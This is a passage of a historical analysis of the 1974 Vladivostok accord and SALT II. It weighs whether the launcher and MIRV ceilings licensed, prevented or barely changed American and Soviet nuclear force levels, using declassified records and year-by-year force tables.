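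The same thing happened the next morning with heavy missiles. Ford asked for a limit of 200 on Soviet heavy missiles with MIRVs, and offered in return to give up air-launched missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometers. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his own delegation that the Soviet Union would not want more than 200 anyway. Brezhnev and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko insisted on the right to exceed that number, and Ford kept the right to the long-range missiles. Kissinger said he would bet any amount that neither side would use these rights, but "it seems that weapons designers have won." The exchange appears in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for November 24. Kissinger's bet on the Soviet missiles was rash, since Colby had told the council in September that the SS-18, a heavy missile then being tested with MIRVs, might go into about 300 silos.

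The MIRV ceiling had a different origin, since 1,320 was the American figure and Brezhnev accepted it. Ford's talking points for December 2 described the MIRV limits as the best that American negotiators could get after a year of seeking stricter ones. Kissinger said publicly that the United States had set the number to fit its own minimum program. Both statements can be true, because Moscow would not accept fewer MIRVed launchers than the Americans, who would not cut their own number enough to endanger Trident. Moscow had earlier rejected 1,100 for the United States and 700 for itself, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for another meeting that autumn.

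Kissinger later argued that holding out for lower numbers had backfired. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he recalled that some officials had wanted to limit the Soviet Union to 360 MIRVed land-based missiles. The administration had also thought Brezhnev's 1974 offer of 1,000 MIRVed missiles intolerable, yet SALT II allowed 1,200. The comparison slightly overstates his case, because part of the difference comes from five more years of production: the 1974 offer was for an agreement ending around 1980, while SALT II ran through 1985.

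He also told the council that the accord "could not have been made at any lower level." The United States had barely tested this, since it proposed 2,200 launchers in October and accepted the Soviet figure of 2,400 in its next offer. Sloss thought that Ford, a few months into his presidency, might have got somewhat lower figures by waiting. But he also thought waiting was risky, because within months the Soviet Union would be deploying MIRVs and the United States would be entering an election campaign.

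### Whether 200 launchers made a difference

Kissinger's remark that it made no difference whether the ceiling was 2,400 or 2,200 is hard to dispute as a statement about nuclear war. Brezhnev had said something similar in October, when he asked what difference 100 rockets made to countries that had thousands.

But the remark weakens Kissinger's defense of the accord. If 200 launchers don't matter, then holding the Soviet Union to 2,400, when the intelligence agencies thought it would most likely reach 2,600, was not much of an achievement. He could reply that the projected difference in MIRVed missiles was larger, but when he defended the accord in public, he said that a few hundred of those were not decisive either, once there were enough to threaten missile silos.

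Kissinger wrote that reductions would be easier to negotiate because the choice among 2,400, 2,200 and 2,000 was not decisive, but the talks he had just finished suggest otherwise. For Brezhnev, the 200 launchers meant scrapping missiles, and for Ford, they meant defending an unequal agreement before Congress. Neither concern had much to do with fighting a war, and both would apply again at the next round of cuts.

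### Carter's attempt to go lower

Carter tested this in March 1977, when he sent Vance to Moscow with two proposals, which Matthew Oyos describes in an article on Carter's arms control policy. The first resembled the Vladivostok accord with a 10 percent reduction. The second would have made sweeping cuts, leaving each country just enough weapons to deter an attack. Carter also wanted a five-year ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leaders rejected everything, and after two more years of negotiation Carter signed a treaty much like the one he had inherited.

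Defenders of SALT II could cite this as evidence that lower ceilings were out of reach. It is better evidence than anything from 1974, because Washington had now asked for lower ceilings, but the numbers were not the only problem. Carter had made his proposals public before Soviet leaders saw them, and he was criticizing their human rights record. They also resented his attempt to discard years of work. Moscow later agreed to the 2,250 ceiling, so 2,400 was not the lowest it would ever accept.

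The cap did not soon lead to the reductions its defenders had promised. At the signing in Vienna, Carter asked Brezhnev to cut strategic arms by 5 percent a year for five years and to aim for limits half as high in SALT III. Brezhnev refused the yearly cuts and would not commit himself on SALT III.

### The view that the ceilings followed existing programs

Aviation Week wrote on December 9, 1974, that the accord let both countries carry on with their plans, and the same issue carried an article headed "U. S. to Press MX Development." Paul Doty reached a similar judgment from the arms control side in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (1975). He wrote that the numbers were so large that "only after these ceilings are reached will the limits begin to be felt." He still thought the accord useful because it had cleared away old disputes, including the one over American aircraft in Europe,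 and given later negotiators a framework.

Sloss supplied much of the evidence for this view. In the late 1960s the United States had decided to add warheads instead of launchers, and the Soviet Union also seemed to be replacing old missiles more than adding new ones. Colby's charts for the council showed the same pattern, with warhead numbers rising on both sides while launcher numbers stayed fairly stable. A ceiling on launchers would therefore limit something neither country much wanted to increase. The MIRV ceiling was high enough for the planned American deployments and let the Soviet Union add about 120 MIRVed missiles a year. Soviet crews had installed 250 to 300 missiles a year at their peak in the 1960s, so the ceiling was below what the Soviet Union could build, but not necessarily below what it intended to build.

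Sloss's third group of critics rejected the usual models in which each side builds in response to the other, which gave them a theoretical reason to expect little effect from the ceilings. Sloss was inclined to agree, calling "arms race" a poor description of a complex interaction.

The Federation of American Scientists wrote in its February 1979 newsletter that SALT II very probably prevented "hardly a single thing either side desired to do." For that reason, it argued, both governments might observe the limits even if the Senate rejected the treaty. Both sides later kept to most of the limits, but Soviet forces stayed above the 2,250 ceiling. This fits the idea that governments keep to limits that require little change from them, although Moscow could also say that it owed no cuts under a treaty the United States had not ratified.

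Thomas Schelling, an economist and a founder of arms control theory, thought both the critics and the defenders were arguing about the wrong thing. In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985–86), he wrote that negotiations often seemed to be "driving the arms race," which resembles the licensing charge, but he was not asking for lower ceilings. He objected to "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers," and said that nobody had given a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, apart from saving money (quoted in Krepon, *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He wanted weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate but could not destroy the other side's forces first. By that standard, 2,400 single-warhead missiles on submarines might be safer than 1,500 missiles with MIRVs in silos.

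Krepon agreed that weapons designed to destroy other weapons lead to excess, but he thought numbers still showed whether countries were moving in a dangerous direction. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, questions Schelling's assumption about the agreements' purpose. He argues that American leaders used arms control to prevent war by political means, and kept modernizing their forces partly to reassure allies. A ceiling that barely limited weapons programs could still serve that political purpose. Most of Cameron's evidence concerns agreements up to 1972, but Ford similarly told Brezhnev at Vladivostok that an agreement would help make détente irreversible.

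### Facts that would decide among the three positions

Much of the debate was about things neither side could see at the time, such as Soviet plans. In an imaginary dialogue in the federation's newsletter, one speaker said that the Soviet Union would have built hundreds more missiles without the treaty. The other replied that it already had enough, and that fear of an American response would have held it back. The three positions imply different answers about what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaty.

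| Question | If the ceilings licensed a buildup | If they prevented a larger one | If they changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| What force did Soviet leaders plan before November 1974? | Smaller than the ceilings allowed | Well above the ceilings | Close to the ceilings |
| What did American officials do with the room they had? | Added weapons, or kept old ones, to fill it | Dropped programs meant to match a larger Soviet force | Followed their existing schedules |
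| Which launchers did the Soviet Union dismantle? | Few, while it built up its MIRVs to the limit | Ones it would otherwise have kept | Ones it was about to retire |
| What happened to weapons outside the count? | They grew because of the limits | They grew less than they would have in an open race | They grew as planned |

The ceilings' effects could differ between the two countries and between classes of weapon. The same ceilings could have forced the Soviet Union to scrap some silos, left its MIRV program untouched and given the Pentagon a reason to keep B-52s it would otherwise have retired.

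## Whether forces rose to the ceilings

Neither country built up to 2,400 launchers. The American total fell for most of the period, while the Soviet total was above that ceiling in 1979 and remained above it. In the narrower MIRV classes, however, both countries came within two launchers of a limit, and in November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one of these limits.

In *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1987) estimated both forces year by year for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The table gives their figures for the end of selected years. The limits on ICBMs and SLBMs come from the 1972 agreement, and those on the totals from SALT II.

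| Launchers | Limit | 1972 | 1974 | 1976 | 1979 | 1981 | 1983 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,040 | 1,005 |
| US SLBMs | 710 | 656 | 656 | 656 | 656 | 536 | 568 | 640 |
| US bombers | none | 457 | 396 | 382 | 376 | 376 | 297 | 312 |
| US total | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,167 | 2,106 | 2,092 | 2,086 | 1,966 | 1,905 | 1,957 |
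| Soviet ICBMs | 1,618 | 1,547 | 1,587 | 1,539 | 1,398 | 1,398 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Soviet SLBMs | 950 | 503 | 679 | 849 | 993 | 1,038 | 978 | 948 |
| Soviet bombers | none | 157 | 157 | 157 | 157 | 157 | 167 | 160 |
| Soviet total | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,207 | 2,423 | 2,545 | 2,548 | 2,593 | 2,543 | 2,506 |

These totals do not match the official declarations. They leave out American B-52s in storage, which the treaty counted, and include missiles on old Soviet submarines, which it did not. They also include about 60 FB-111 medium bombers. Norris, Arkin and Cochran describe the FB-111 as covered by the SALT treaties, but SALT II names only the B-52 and the B-1 as American heavy bombers.

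### The American total

The highest American total in the official exchanges was 2,284, for November 1978, which was 116 below the ceiling of 2,400. That total included 574 bombers, of which only 316 were B-52s with operational units. The treaty count cannot have risen much afterwards. At the end of 1986 the United States had 1,645 missile launchers. If it had kept every bomber it declared in 1979 and added its first 18 B-1Bs, its total would have been 2,236, below even the lower ceiling of 2,250.

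At Vladivostok, Kissinger had told Brezhnev that the United States could reach 2,400 by keeping old B-52s and Polaris submarines. Instead, the United States retired many of the bombers and all of the Polaris missiles. Submarine missile tubes fell from 656 to 536 between 1979 and 1981, and the last Polaris missile went off duty in February 1982. The Air Force cut its operational B-52s from 316 in 1981 to 241 in 1983. It also retired the Titan II, an ICBM from 1963, and had four of the original 54 left at the end of 1986. These launchers would have filled the room under the ceiling, so their retirement is good evidence that 2,400 did not become a planning target in Washington.

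Ford's talk of an "obligation" could still have slowed the decline. In the table, the American total fell by only 20 between 1974 and 1979, and then by 181 in the next four years. But according to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States had not increased its missile launchers since 1967, so it had already kept the number steady for seven years when it agreed to a ceiling of 2,400.

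### The Soviet total

The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers in June 1979, and its total hardly changed over the next decade. The best figures for its ICBMs come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. A table from these papers in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) lists 1,398 ICBMs for every year from 1980 to 1990 except 1985, when there were 1,397.

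The best source on submarine missiles is *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in the 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They counted 983 missiles, including 39 on old Golf-class boats outside the treaty's definition. The remaining 944, together with 1,398 ICBMs and about 160 bombers, gave the Soviet Union roughly 2,502 launchers at the start of 1986, two fewer than at the signing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* puts the Soviet force at 2,500 in 1990.

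If the treaty had taken effect, Moscow would have had to dismantle 254 launchers. It never did, and Soviet leaders apparently treated the level they had declared in 1979 as their ceiling and stayed close to it. American officials accused them of exceeding the limit. A Pentagon paper attached to Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written in November 1986, lists "exceeding the permitted number" of launchers among the Soviet violations, but does not give the number. If it was the 2,504 declared in 1979, a few aircraft could have determined whether the Soviet Union was over the limit. In 1985 the Soviet Union said that it had converted 15 Bison bombers into tankers, but the United States still counted them as bombers because their exteriors had not changed.

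### Submarine launchers and the figure of 950

The 1972 agreement limited the Soviet Union to 950 submarine tubes and, as the Arms Control Association notes, 62 modern missile submarines. The Soviet Union declared exactly 950 tubes for November 1978 and again in June 1979. In 1986, nine years after the agreement expired, Arkin and colleagues counted exactly 62 modern submarines.

The Soviet Union went from 740 submarine missile tubes to the ceiling of 950, but because of the swap rule, its ICBM launchers fell from an estimated 1,618 to 1,398. Its missile total therefore went from 2,358 to 2,348. The ceiling allowed the Soviet Union to move launchers from land to sea, where they were harder to attack, but not to have more of them.

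The Soviet Union did not always dismantle old launchers on time. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group* (1976) describes the agreed procedures, which required the Soviet Union to begin dismantling old launchers when a new submarine started its sea trials and to finish within four months. By March 1, 1976, it should have dismantled 51 launchers, but it had completely dismantled only eight. In April its representatives admitted the delay, and on June 1 they reported that all 51 were finished. Meanwhile, five more submarines with 72 tubes had begun trials or were about to. By late October, the Soviet Union should have dismantled or begun dismantling 123 old launchers, and satellite photographs showed work at sites with 108.

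These launchers held the SS-7 and SS-8, early ICBMs that the Soviet Union was replacing. Giving them up did reduce forces in one class, but it was probably not a difficult concession.

### Trading old launchers for new ones

Both governments later retired old weapons to stay within limits that neither had ratified. In July 1986 a British minister, Lynda Chalker, told Parliament that the Soviet Union had withdrawn older systems as it deployed new ones, and that the number it removed "relates directly to the number of new systems deployed" (Hansard, 1986).

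Arkin and colleagues list what the Soviet Union gave up in 1985. It retired 70 SS-11s, ICBMs from the 1960s, as it deployed 45 SS-25s, new mobile missiles with one warhead each. Arkin and colleagues expected most or all of the SS-11s to be retired even without arms control. The Soviet Union also cut the tails off 15 Bison bombers and left them in the open at an airfield so that American satellites could photograph them. It retired at least ten old Bear bombers to make room for new ones, and withdrew two Yankee-class submarines and an older Hotel-class submarine as new ones came into service.

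Podvig's table, drawn from Kataev's papers, includes 100 of these SS-11s that stood in their silos without warheads from 1980 to 1984. In 1985 they disappear from the table and 99 SS-25s appear. The numbers are higher than those American intelligence had at the time, but the pattern is the same. The timing suggests that the Soviet military kept the unarmed missiles partly to exchange them for new ones, though they might also have been useful as decoys. Under a limit on launchers, a country that keeps a useless missile in a silo can replace it with a new launcher later. The more than 200 American bombers that counted under the treaty without serving in operational units could have had the same value, although the United States had plenty of room under the aggregate ceiling.

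Neither government had much reason to scrap a launcher until it had a replacement ready. A ceiling can therefore keep a declared total high without causing anyone to build a weapon.

### How the Soviet Union reached 818 MIRVed ICBMs

In June 1979 the Soviet Union had 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, against a limit of 820. For each year from 1984 to 1986, Podvig lists 308 launchers for the SS-18, 360 for the SS-19 and 150 for the SS-17, a total of 818.

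Only about 780 of the Soviet missiles counted toward SALT II's limit of 820 had MIRVs. Thirty of the SS-18s carried a single 20-megaton warhead, and ten of the SS-17 silos belonged to Perimeter, a backup system for commanding the missile force. These still counted toward the limit because the treaty counted launchers by type, whatever they held.

The rule also explains how the number grew. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the two fields where every silo counted, there had been 120 SS-11 launchers in 1972. Podvig lists 120 SS-11s of a version called the UR-100U, which the Soviet Union deployed in hardened silos. Each carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately, so they were not MIRVed missiles. If these were the missiles at the two fields, the treaty count works out as follows:

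| Launchers counted as MIRVed | 1978 | 1980 | 1984–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 176 | 308 | 308 |
| SS-19 | 170 | 300 | 360 |
| SS-17 | 110 | 150 | 150 |
| SS-11 (UR-100U) | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 576 | 818 | 818 |

The first total exactly matches the figure the two governments agreed on for November 1, 1978, which strongly supports the reconstruction. The reconstruction also implies that the Soviet Union reached 818 by 1980, about five years before the treaty was due to expire. After that, it replaced the last 60 SS-11s in the count with SS-19s and modernized the other missiles, but added no more launchers to the class.

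Work had begun before the treaty was signed. Podvig marks 60 old heavy-missile silos as under reconstruction in 1978. For 1979 he marks 150 silos, which bring the 668 that already counted to 818 again. So within months of the signing, Soviet crews had finished or started all the silos they would ever have in this class under the treaty. Construction on that scale takes planning, so the planners must have had a number close to 820 in mind during the negotiations. Either they planned the program to fit the draft treaty, or the negotiators set the limit to fit the program.

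### The American MIRV limits and the 131st bomber

The United States also approached a limit, going from 1,046 MIRVed missiles in 1979 to 1,198 by the end of 1985, when 550 were on land and 648 on submarines. The ceiling for that class was 1,200. The next table compares both countries' forces at the start of 1986 with the three MIRV limits. The Soviet figures include 40 Bear bombers with cruise missiles and the missiles on three submarines still in sea trials.

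| Class | SALT II limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 818 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,198 | 1,154 |
| MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | 1,306 | 1,194 |

The American figure was so close to 1,200 because the Reagan administration had scrapped a submarine to stay under that limit. In September 1985 a new Trident submarine, the *Alaska*, began sea trials with 24 tubes, which would have brought the United States to 1,214. Dismantling the *Sam Rayburn*, an older Poseidon boat with 16 tubes, brought the number down to 1,198. Reagan had announced that decision in June, and in a later statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), he called it going "the extra mile."

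The next Trident, the *Nevada*, raised the same problem in May 1986, when it would have brought the count to 1,222. This time Reagan renounced the SALT limits, but in the same May 27 announcement he retired two more Poseidon boats, the *Nathan Hale* and the *Nathanael Greene*. The administration said this was to save money. Norris, Cochran and colleagues report in *Nuclear weapons*, the equivalent chapter of the 1987 yearbook, that the *Greene* had run aground in the Irish Sea in April and suffered major damage. The count fell to 1,190, so the United States stayed within the limits for six months after renouncing them.

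With 1,190 MIRVed missiles, the United States could deploy up to 130 bombers with long-range cruise missiles without exceeding the combined limit of 1,320. The Air Force had been converting B-52s to carry the cruise missiles since 1981 and expected to finish in 1990.

Reagan's advisers discussed the date of the breach at length. Before the autumn round of arms talks, Poindexter, the national security adviser, recommended waiting until near the end of the year. He expected a summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December, and he did not want to provoke Congress before it had settled the defense budget or create an issue just before the November elections. He thought a delay would carry "no significant military penalties." He added that if Congress cut the budget, the administration might retire some old weapons to save money, which would avoid or postpone the breach.

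In August the House of Representatives voted 225 to 186 to forbid spending on weapons that would exceed the limits. The Senate would agree only to a nonbinding appeal, and the final bill used the Senate's wording.

The bomber left its hangar in San Antonio on November 12. The administration decided not to count it until it joined its unit, and on November 28 it landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas, as the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported. Three days earlier, Reagan's advisers had agreed unanimously to go ahead without retiring anything in exchange. Retiring either of two Poseidon submarines due for expensive overhauls that year would have made room for 16 more bombers, but the advisers wanted to keep both. On December 5 the Soviet government said it would observe the treaty "for the time being," but that it now had grounds to consider itself free of its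 commitments.

### A target reached or a restraint that held

If a country has 818 launchers under a limit of 820, its planners may have built up to the limit because the treaty allowed it. Or they may have wanted 1,000 and stopped because of the treaty. Or negotiators may have set the limit to match a program that would have stopped there anyway. In all three cases the force would rise and then level off just below the limit, so the final number is not enough to tell which happened.

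One way to tell these apart is to see what a government did once a limit no longer bound it. If the limit had been holding the force down, the force should have grown. But the Soviet count of MIRVed ICBMs fell after 1986. Adding the new SS-24 to the older types in Podvig's table gives 811 launchers in 1987, 810 in 1988, 788 in 1989 and 744 in 1990. This counts against the idea that the Soviet military badly wanted more of these missiles. The evidence would be stronger if Moscow had renounced the limits outright and had not been negotiating deep cuts in the same years.

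The American record on cruise-missile bombers is clearer. The Air Force's schedule ran four years past the point at which the bombers broke the limit of 1,320, so it was not aiming for that number. The limit did restrain the total for a while, until the administration abandoned it. By contrast, the United States still had 1,190 MIRVed missiles at the end of 1987, although the limit of 1,200 on them was gone.

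When he dropped the SALT limits, Reagan promised that the United States would not deploy more launchers than the Soviet Union, assuming no significant change in the threat. By the estimates of Norris, Arkin and Cochran, this promise left room for about 550 more American launchers, far more than the Vladivostok accord ever left. A year later the American total had risen by 44, mainly because new B-1Bs were entering service. One year is a short test, but nobody seems to have treated the Soviet total as a target.

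What a government gave up to stay under a limit also helps show whether the limit restrained it. The submarine *Sam Rayburn* is the best case of a restraint that held, since the White House scrapped it expressly to stay below the limit of 1,200. The Soviet Union dismantled mostly old weapons, some of them without warheads, to make room for new submarines, bombers and mobile missiles. Its MIRVed ICBMs simply stopped at 818.

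A military that valued every permitted MIRV would not have put single warheads on 30 of its largest missiles, as the Soviet Union did, when each could have carried ten. Thirty missiles is a small number, but they took up places under the sublimit that could have gone to 300 warheads.

Podvig thinks that internal factors, "not necessarily" arms control, set the scale of the Soviet ICBM program. In his account, the government chose three different MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos, and that cost was apparently the main reason it did not deploy more. This would explain why the program stopped, but not why it stopped just two short of the sublimit of 820, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Vladivostok accord had no separate limit on MIRVed ICBMs, so negotiators must have settled on 820 between November 1974 and June 1979.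 If Soviet planners had already chosen a number close to 820 before the accord, the sublimit was based on the program.

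## What would have been built without the ceilings

On October 7, 1974, almost seven weeks before the Vladivostok accord, Kissinger described the strategic force that the United States expected to have in the 1980s to the National Security Council. It had about 2,000 launchers, 400 fewer than Ford would soon agree to allow. Soviet planners had a target for the number of warheads on land-based missiles, but it became public only after the Cold War. These plans are better evidence of what each country would have built without the ceilings than the forecasts that officials quoted at the time.

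### The American plan for 2,000 launchers

The United States had no formal program for the 1980s, because its projections stopped at about 1980. But according to the State Department's minutes of the October meeting, Kissinger expected a force of 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 740 submarine missiles (240 of them on new Trident submarines) and 240 B-1 bombers. The older B-52s and the Polaris missiles would be retired. The table compares this outline with Norris, Arkin and Cochran's estimate of the force at the end of 1986.

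| Launchers | Outline of October 1974 | End of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| SLBMs | 740 | 640 |
| Bombers | 240 | 312 |
| Total | 1,980 | 1,957 |

The 1986 figure includes about 60 FB-111s, which Kissinger left out, so the comparable total is about 1,900. The close match is partly luck, since only 18 of the B-1s had arrived and old B-52s were filling in for the rest. Still, if the ceiling of 2,400 had increased American forces, the total should have been above the outline, but it was slightly below.

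Schlesinger told the council that 2,250 strategic delivery vehicles would be easy to reach, because the Air Force could keep 250 B-52s into the 1990s. Keeping the Polaris missiles as well would allow 2,600, for about a billion dollars a year. The Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 fell between these two levels.

Ford asked what the point was of having rights to launchers that Congress might not fund. Schlesinger answered that a treaty should not hold a future government to unequal numbers. He cared more about the right to the launchers than about having them, and said he would prefer an equal ceiling of 2,000 or 2,200. General Brown wanted equal totals and "a downward trend." He also told Ford that the United States had more MIRV capacity than it needed and was not loading its Poseidon missiles fully. Kissinger thought the Soviet Union might accept equal totals of 2,500, but that he would then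 have to defend an agreement "which required us to increase our numbers."

### Old weapons kept for the talks

Kissinger listed about 2,150 American launchers that day. The United States was keeping roughly 250 of them only until it had a SALT agreement: 200 older B-52s and some 50 older ICBMs, apparently the Titan IIs. He said the administration would have preferred to retire them already to save money. Without the talks, the American force might have been about 1,900 launchers in 1974.

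In this case the negotiation made the force larger before anyone had agreed on a ceiling. A government that expects to bargain over numbers has a reason not to cut its own first. But the old bombers gave Washington little to bargain with. In the White House's *Talking Points NSC Meeting* (1974), Kissinger admitted that American reductions "probably seem less important to the Soviets" than the cuts Moscow would have to make. He did not think Moscow was also keeping forces to bargain with, because it seemed to have firm plans to go on operating all of them.

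The Vladivostok accord did not lead the United States to retire weapons quickly. The country still had all its Titan missiles when it signed SALT II, and more than 200 of the bombers it declared were outside operational units. Officials may have kept these weapons to use in the next round of bargaining, to maintain the appearance of equality, or to hold in reserve.

Asking for lower ceilings might have enlarged American forces even more, at least at first. Kissinger thought Soviet leaders might accept a ceiling of 2,200 or 2,300, but would accept a much lower one only under the threat of a massive American buildup. They would have to "see we will go up and not just hear us say it." But Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that an agreement that merely ratified both sides' programs would reward the Soviet military. Ford doubted that Congress would pay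 for a buildup, so he could not test Kissinger's theory.

The limits on MIRVs were closer to American plans. The United States planned to have 1,286 MIRVed missiles, which was within the Vladivostok limit but above SALT II's limit of 1,200. *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options* (1979), which the Department of Defense wrote two months before the treaty was signed, includes one set of options that makes the necessary cuts in the Minuteman III force. The Reagan administration later retired Poseidon submarines instead. By the end of 1985 the United States had 88 fewer MIRVed missiles than the 1974 plan called for. Delays in the Trident program may explain part of that gap, but it is the best evidence that a SALT limit kept an American program smaller than planned.

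### What American officials expected the Soviet Union to build

In October, Kissinger used a working figure of 2,500 launchers for the Soviet force: 1,400 ICBMs, 950 SLBMs and 150 bombers. His briefing notes for the December 2 meeting contained higher projections for what would happen without an agreement.

| | All launchers | MIRVed missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Working figure, October 1974 | 2,500 | at least 610 |
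| Most likely program, December 1974 | 2,600 | 1,950 |
| Maximum program, December 1974 | 3,300 | 3,100 |
| Vladivostok ceilings | 2,400 | 1,320 |
| Soviet declaration, June 1979 | 2,504 | 752 |
| Soviet force, start of 1986 | about 2,502 | 1,154 |

Kissinger's working figure was off by only four launchers. But he had described it as the level he expected under the 1972 agreement, and Moscow kept observing most of the SALT limits after that agreement expired. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show what the Soviet Union would have built without any limits.

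Taken at face value, the December projection of 2,600 means that an agreement at the working figure would leave the Soviet Union with about 100 fewer launchers than it would otherwise have, or 200 fewer if Moscow came down to 2,400. Kissinger had explained in October that once the 1972 agreement lapsed in 1977, the Soviet Union could enlarge its force by digging new silos for its new missiles and keeping the old SS-11s where they were. He suspected that this would be cheaper than converting old silos. Both the Vladivostok accord and SALT II kept the ban on new silos, which may have limited the number of Soviet ICBMs more than the aggregate ceiling did.

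Ford wanted to use the projections in public and asked how much he could safely release. Colby cautioned that many were "judgmental and might be open to attack." Intelligence analysts could count the silos under construction, but to project forces into the mid-1980s they had to guess what Soviet leaders would want.

The October minutes show how little American officials knew for certain about Soviet MIRVs. Carl Duckett, a CIA official, said that the Soviet Union was putting an improved SS-11 without MIRVs into 420 silos. That left 610 silos of the same class that could take the new SS-17 and SS-19, besides about 300 for heavier missiles. Kissinger argued that Soviet leaders must want more than 700 MIRVed missiles, since they would otherwise have been crazy to reject his offer of 700. "They may have been crazy," Schlesinger replied, but he then suggested a more plausible reason, that they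 disliked visible inequality as much as the Americans did. If so, their rejection was weak evidence of what they planned to build.

Podvig's archival table supports Duckett's count. From 1976 to 1986 the Soviet Union had exactly 420 of the improved SS-11s in their old silos. By 1984 it had rebuilt 510 of the other 610 silos for the SS-17 and SS-19, and the last 100 held SS-11s without warheads. If SALT II's limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs constrained the Soviet Union at all, it most likely prevented the rebuilding of those 100 silos. Putting SS-19s in them would have added 600 warheads and raised the number of MIRVed ICBM launchers to 918. Cost could also explain why the silos weren't rebuilt, and Podvig favors that explanation.

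The projection of 1,950 MIRVed missiles was not absurd, though it far exceeded the 1,154 that existed in early 1986. The Soviet Union had almost none in November 1974, and its official count then rose by about 165 a year until June 1979. At that pace it would have passed 1,800 by the end of 1985. The count includes some SS-11 silos that held no MIRVs, so the true pace was a little slower. Growth slowed after the land-based program reached 818 launchers in 1980, and further increases came from submarines. Sloss had suggested in 1974 that an agreement might slow the Soviet program by giving Moscow equal status in MIRVs years before it had built the missiles.

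Kissinger's claim about mobile missiles had better support. He told the council on December 2 that the Soviet Union planned 200 or more and would now have to fit them under its ceiling. According to Podvig, Soviet planners in the mid-1970s did intend to deploy about 260 mobile single-warhead missiles, known in the West as the SS-16, by 1985, and a 1977 plan raised the number to about 300. The Soviet government agreed to give the missile up in the SALT II negotiations. It was not satisfied with the SS-16 anyway, and it might have used the new missiles to replace old ones. But if it had added all of them to its existing force, it would have had about 2,800 launchers. This is the strongest evidence that the treaty prevented a Soviet buildup.

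### The forecast of 14,000 ICBM warheads

Podvig cites an American projection that the Soviet Union might have 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. That was the high projection in the 1974 National Intelligence Estimate, an annual joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, and the low projection was about 7,000. Estimates from 1975 to 1979 ranged from 6,500 to 9,000. In 1981–82 the agencies expected about 10,000 by 1988, assuming Moscow would not comply with SALT II.

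Soviet planners settled on 6,200 to 6,500 warheads during a dispute over nuclear strategy in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which insiders called the "small civil war." They meant to reach that range by the early 1980s and stay there. Multiplying the missiles in Podvig's table by the warheads on each, and counting three for the SS-11s that carried three, gives about 6,450 for 1986 and 6,500 for 1988, so the Soviet Union built almost exactly the number it had planned. The low forecast of 1974 was fairly close, and the forecast for 1988 was too high by about half.

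The plan supports the view that the ceilings changed little. Its main outlines came before the Vladivostok accord, and the total stayed the same in later versions even when planners swapped one missile for another. Moscow didn't need an agreement to limit itself to 6,500 warheads, and the MIRV ceilings didn't lead it to plan for more. But some of the planning overlapped with the first SALT talks, so planners may have had a future limit in mind. The figure also covers only ICBMs, so it doesn't show how many submarine missiles or bombers the Soviet Union would have had without the ceilings.

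Podvig took the figure from Kataev's papers and from a 2002 interview with G. K. Khromov, a former official of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission. In the early 1990s, John Hines and two colleagues interviewed senior Soviet officers under a Pentagon contract. The officers strongly supported the view that their side had not sought the ability to strike first or fight a nuclear war. Podvig thought such statements needed corroboration without documents to support them, and the officers had an obvious interest in describing their old plans as defensive. Their statements also concern the purpose of the force, not how large it would have been without SALT.

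One limit, SALT II's freeze on the number of warheads on existing missiles, may have prevented a very large increase. Before the freeze, Soviet designers considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with as many as 18. The deployed versions carried ten and six. If the Soviet Union had put 38 warheads on each of the 278 SS-18s that carried MIRVs in 1986, those missiles alone would have held 10,564. Podvig calls the freeze a success for arms control but adds that the designers may have dropped the idea because it was impractical.

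### Why the forecasts were too high

In April 1989 the CIA reviewed two decades of its own forecasts, and a summary of the review appears in Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a collection of declassified papers. According to the review, the SALT ceiling had become the "governor" of the intelligence agencies' launcher projections by 1971, because analysts assumed that Moscow would stay within it. Their projections of SALT-limited forces were accurate through the 1970s. But analysts had used the limits to make those projections, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether the limits restrained anyone.

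The agencies did much worse at predicting how fast the Soviet Union would replace its weapons. In 1975 they expected it to replace more than 90 percent of its launchers by 1985, but it replaced less than 60 percent. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated the pace, whether analysts assumed a high, moderate or low Soviet effort. Their warhead totals were sometimes right in the mid-1970s because two mistakes cancelled out. They expected too many new missiles, but only about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviet Union eventually deployed.

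Past mistakes partly explain this. In the mid-1960s the agencies had failed to foresee a huge Soviet missile buildup. They then used its pace as a guide to the future, but the Soviet Union never came near that pace again.

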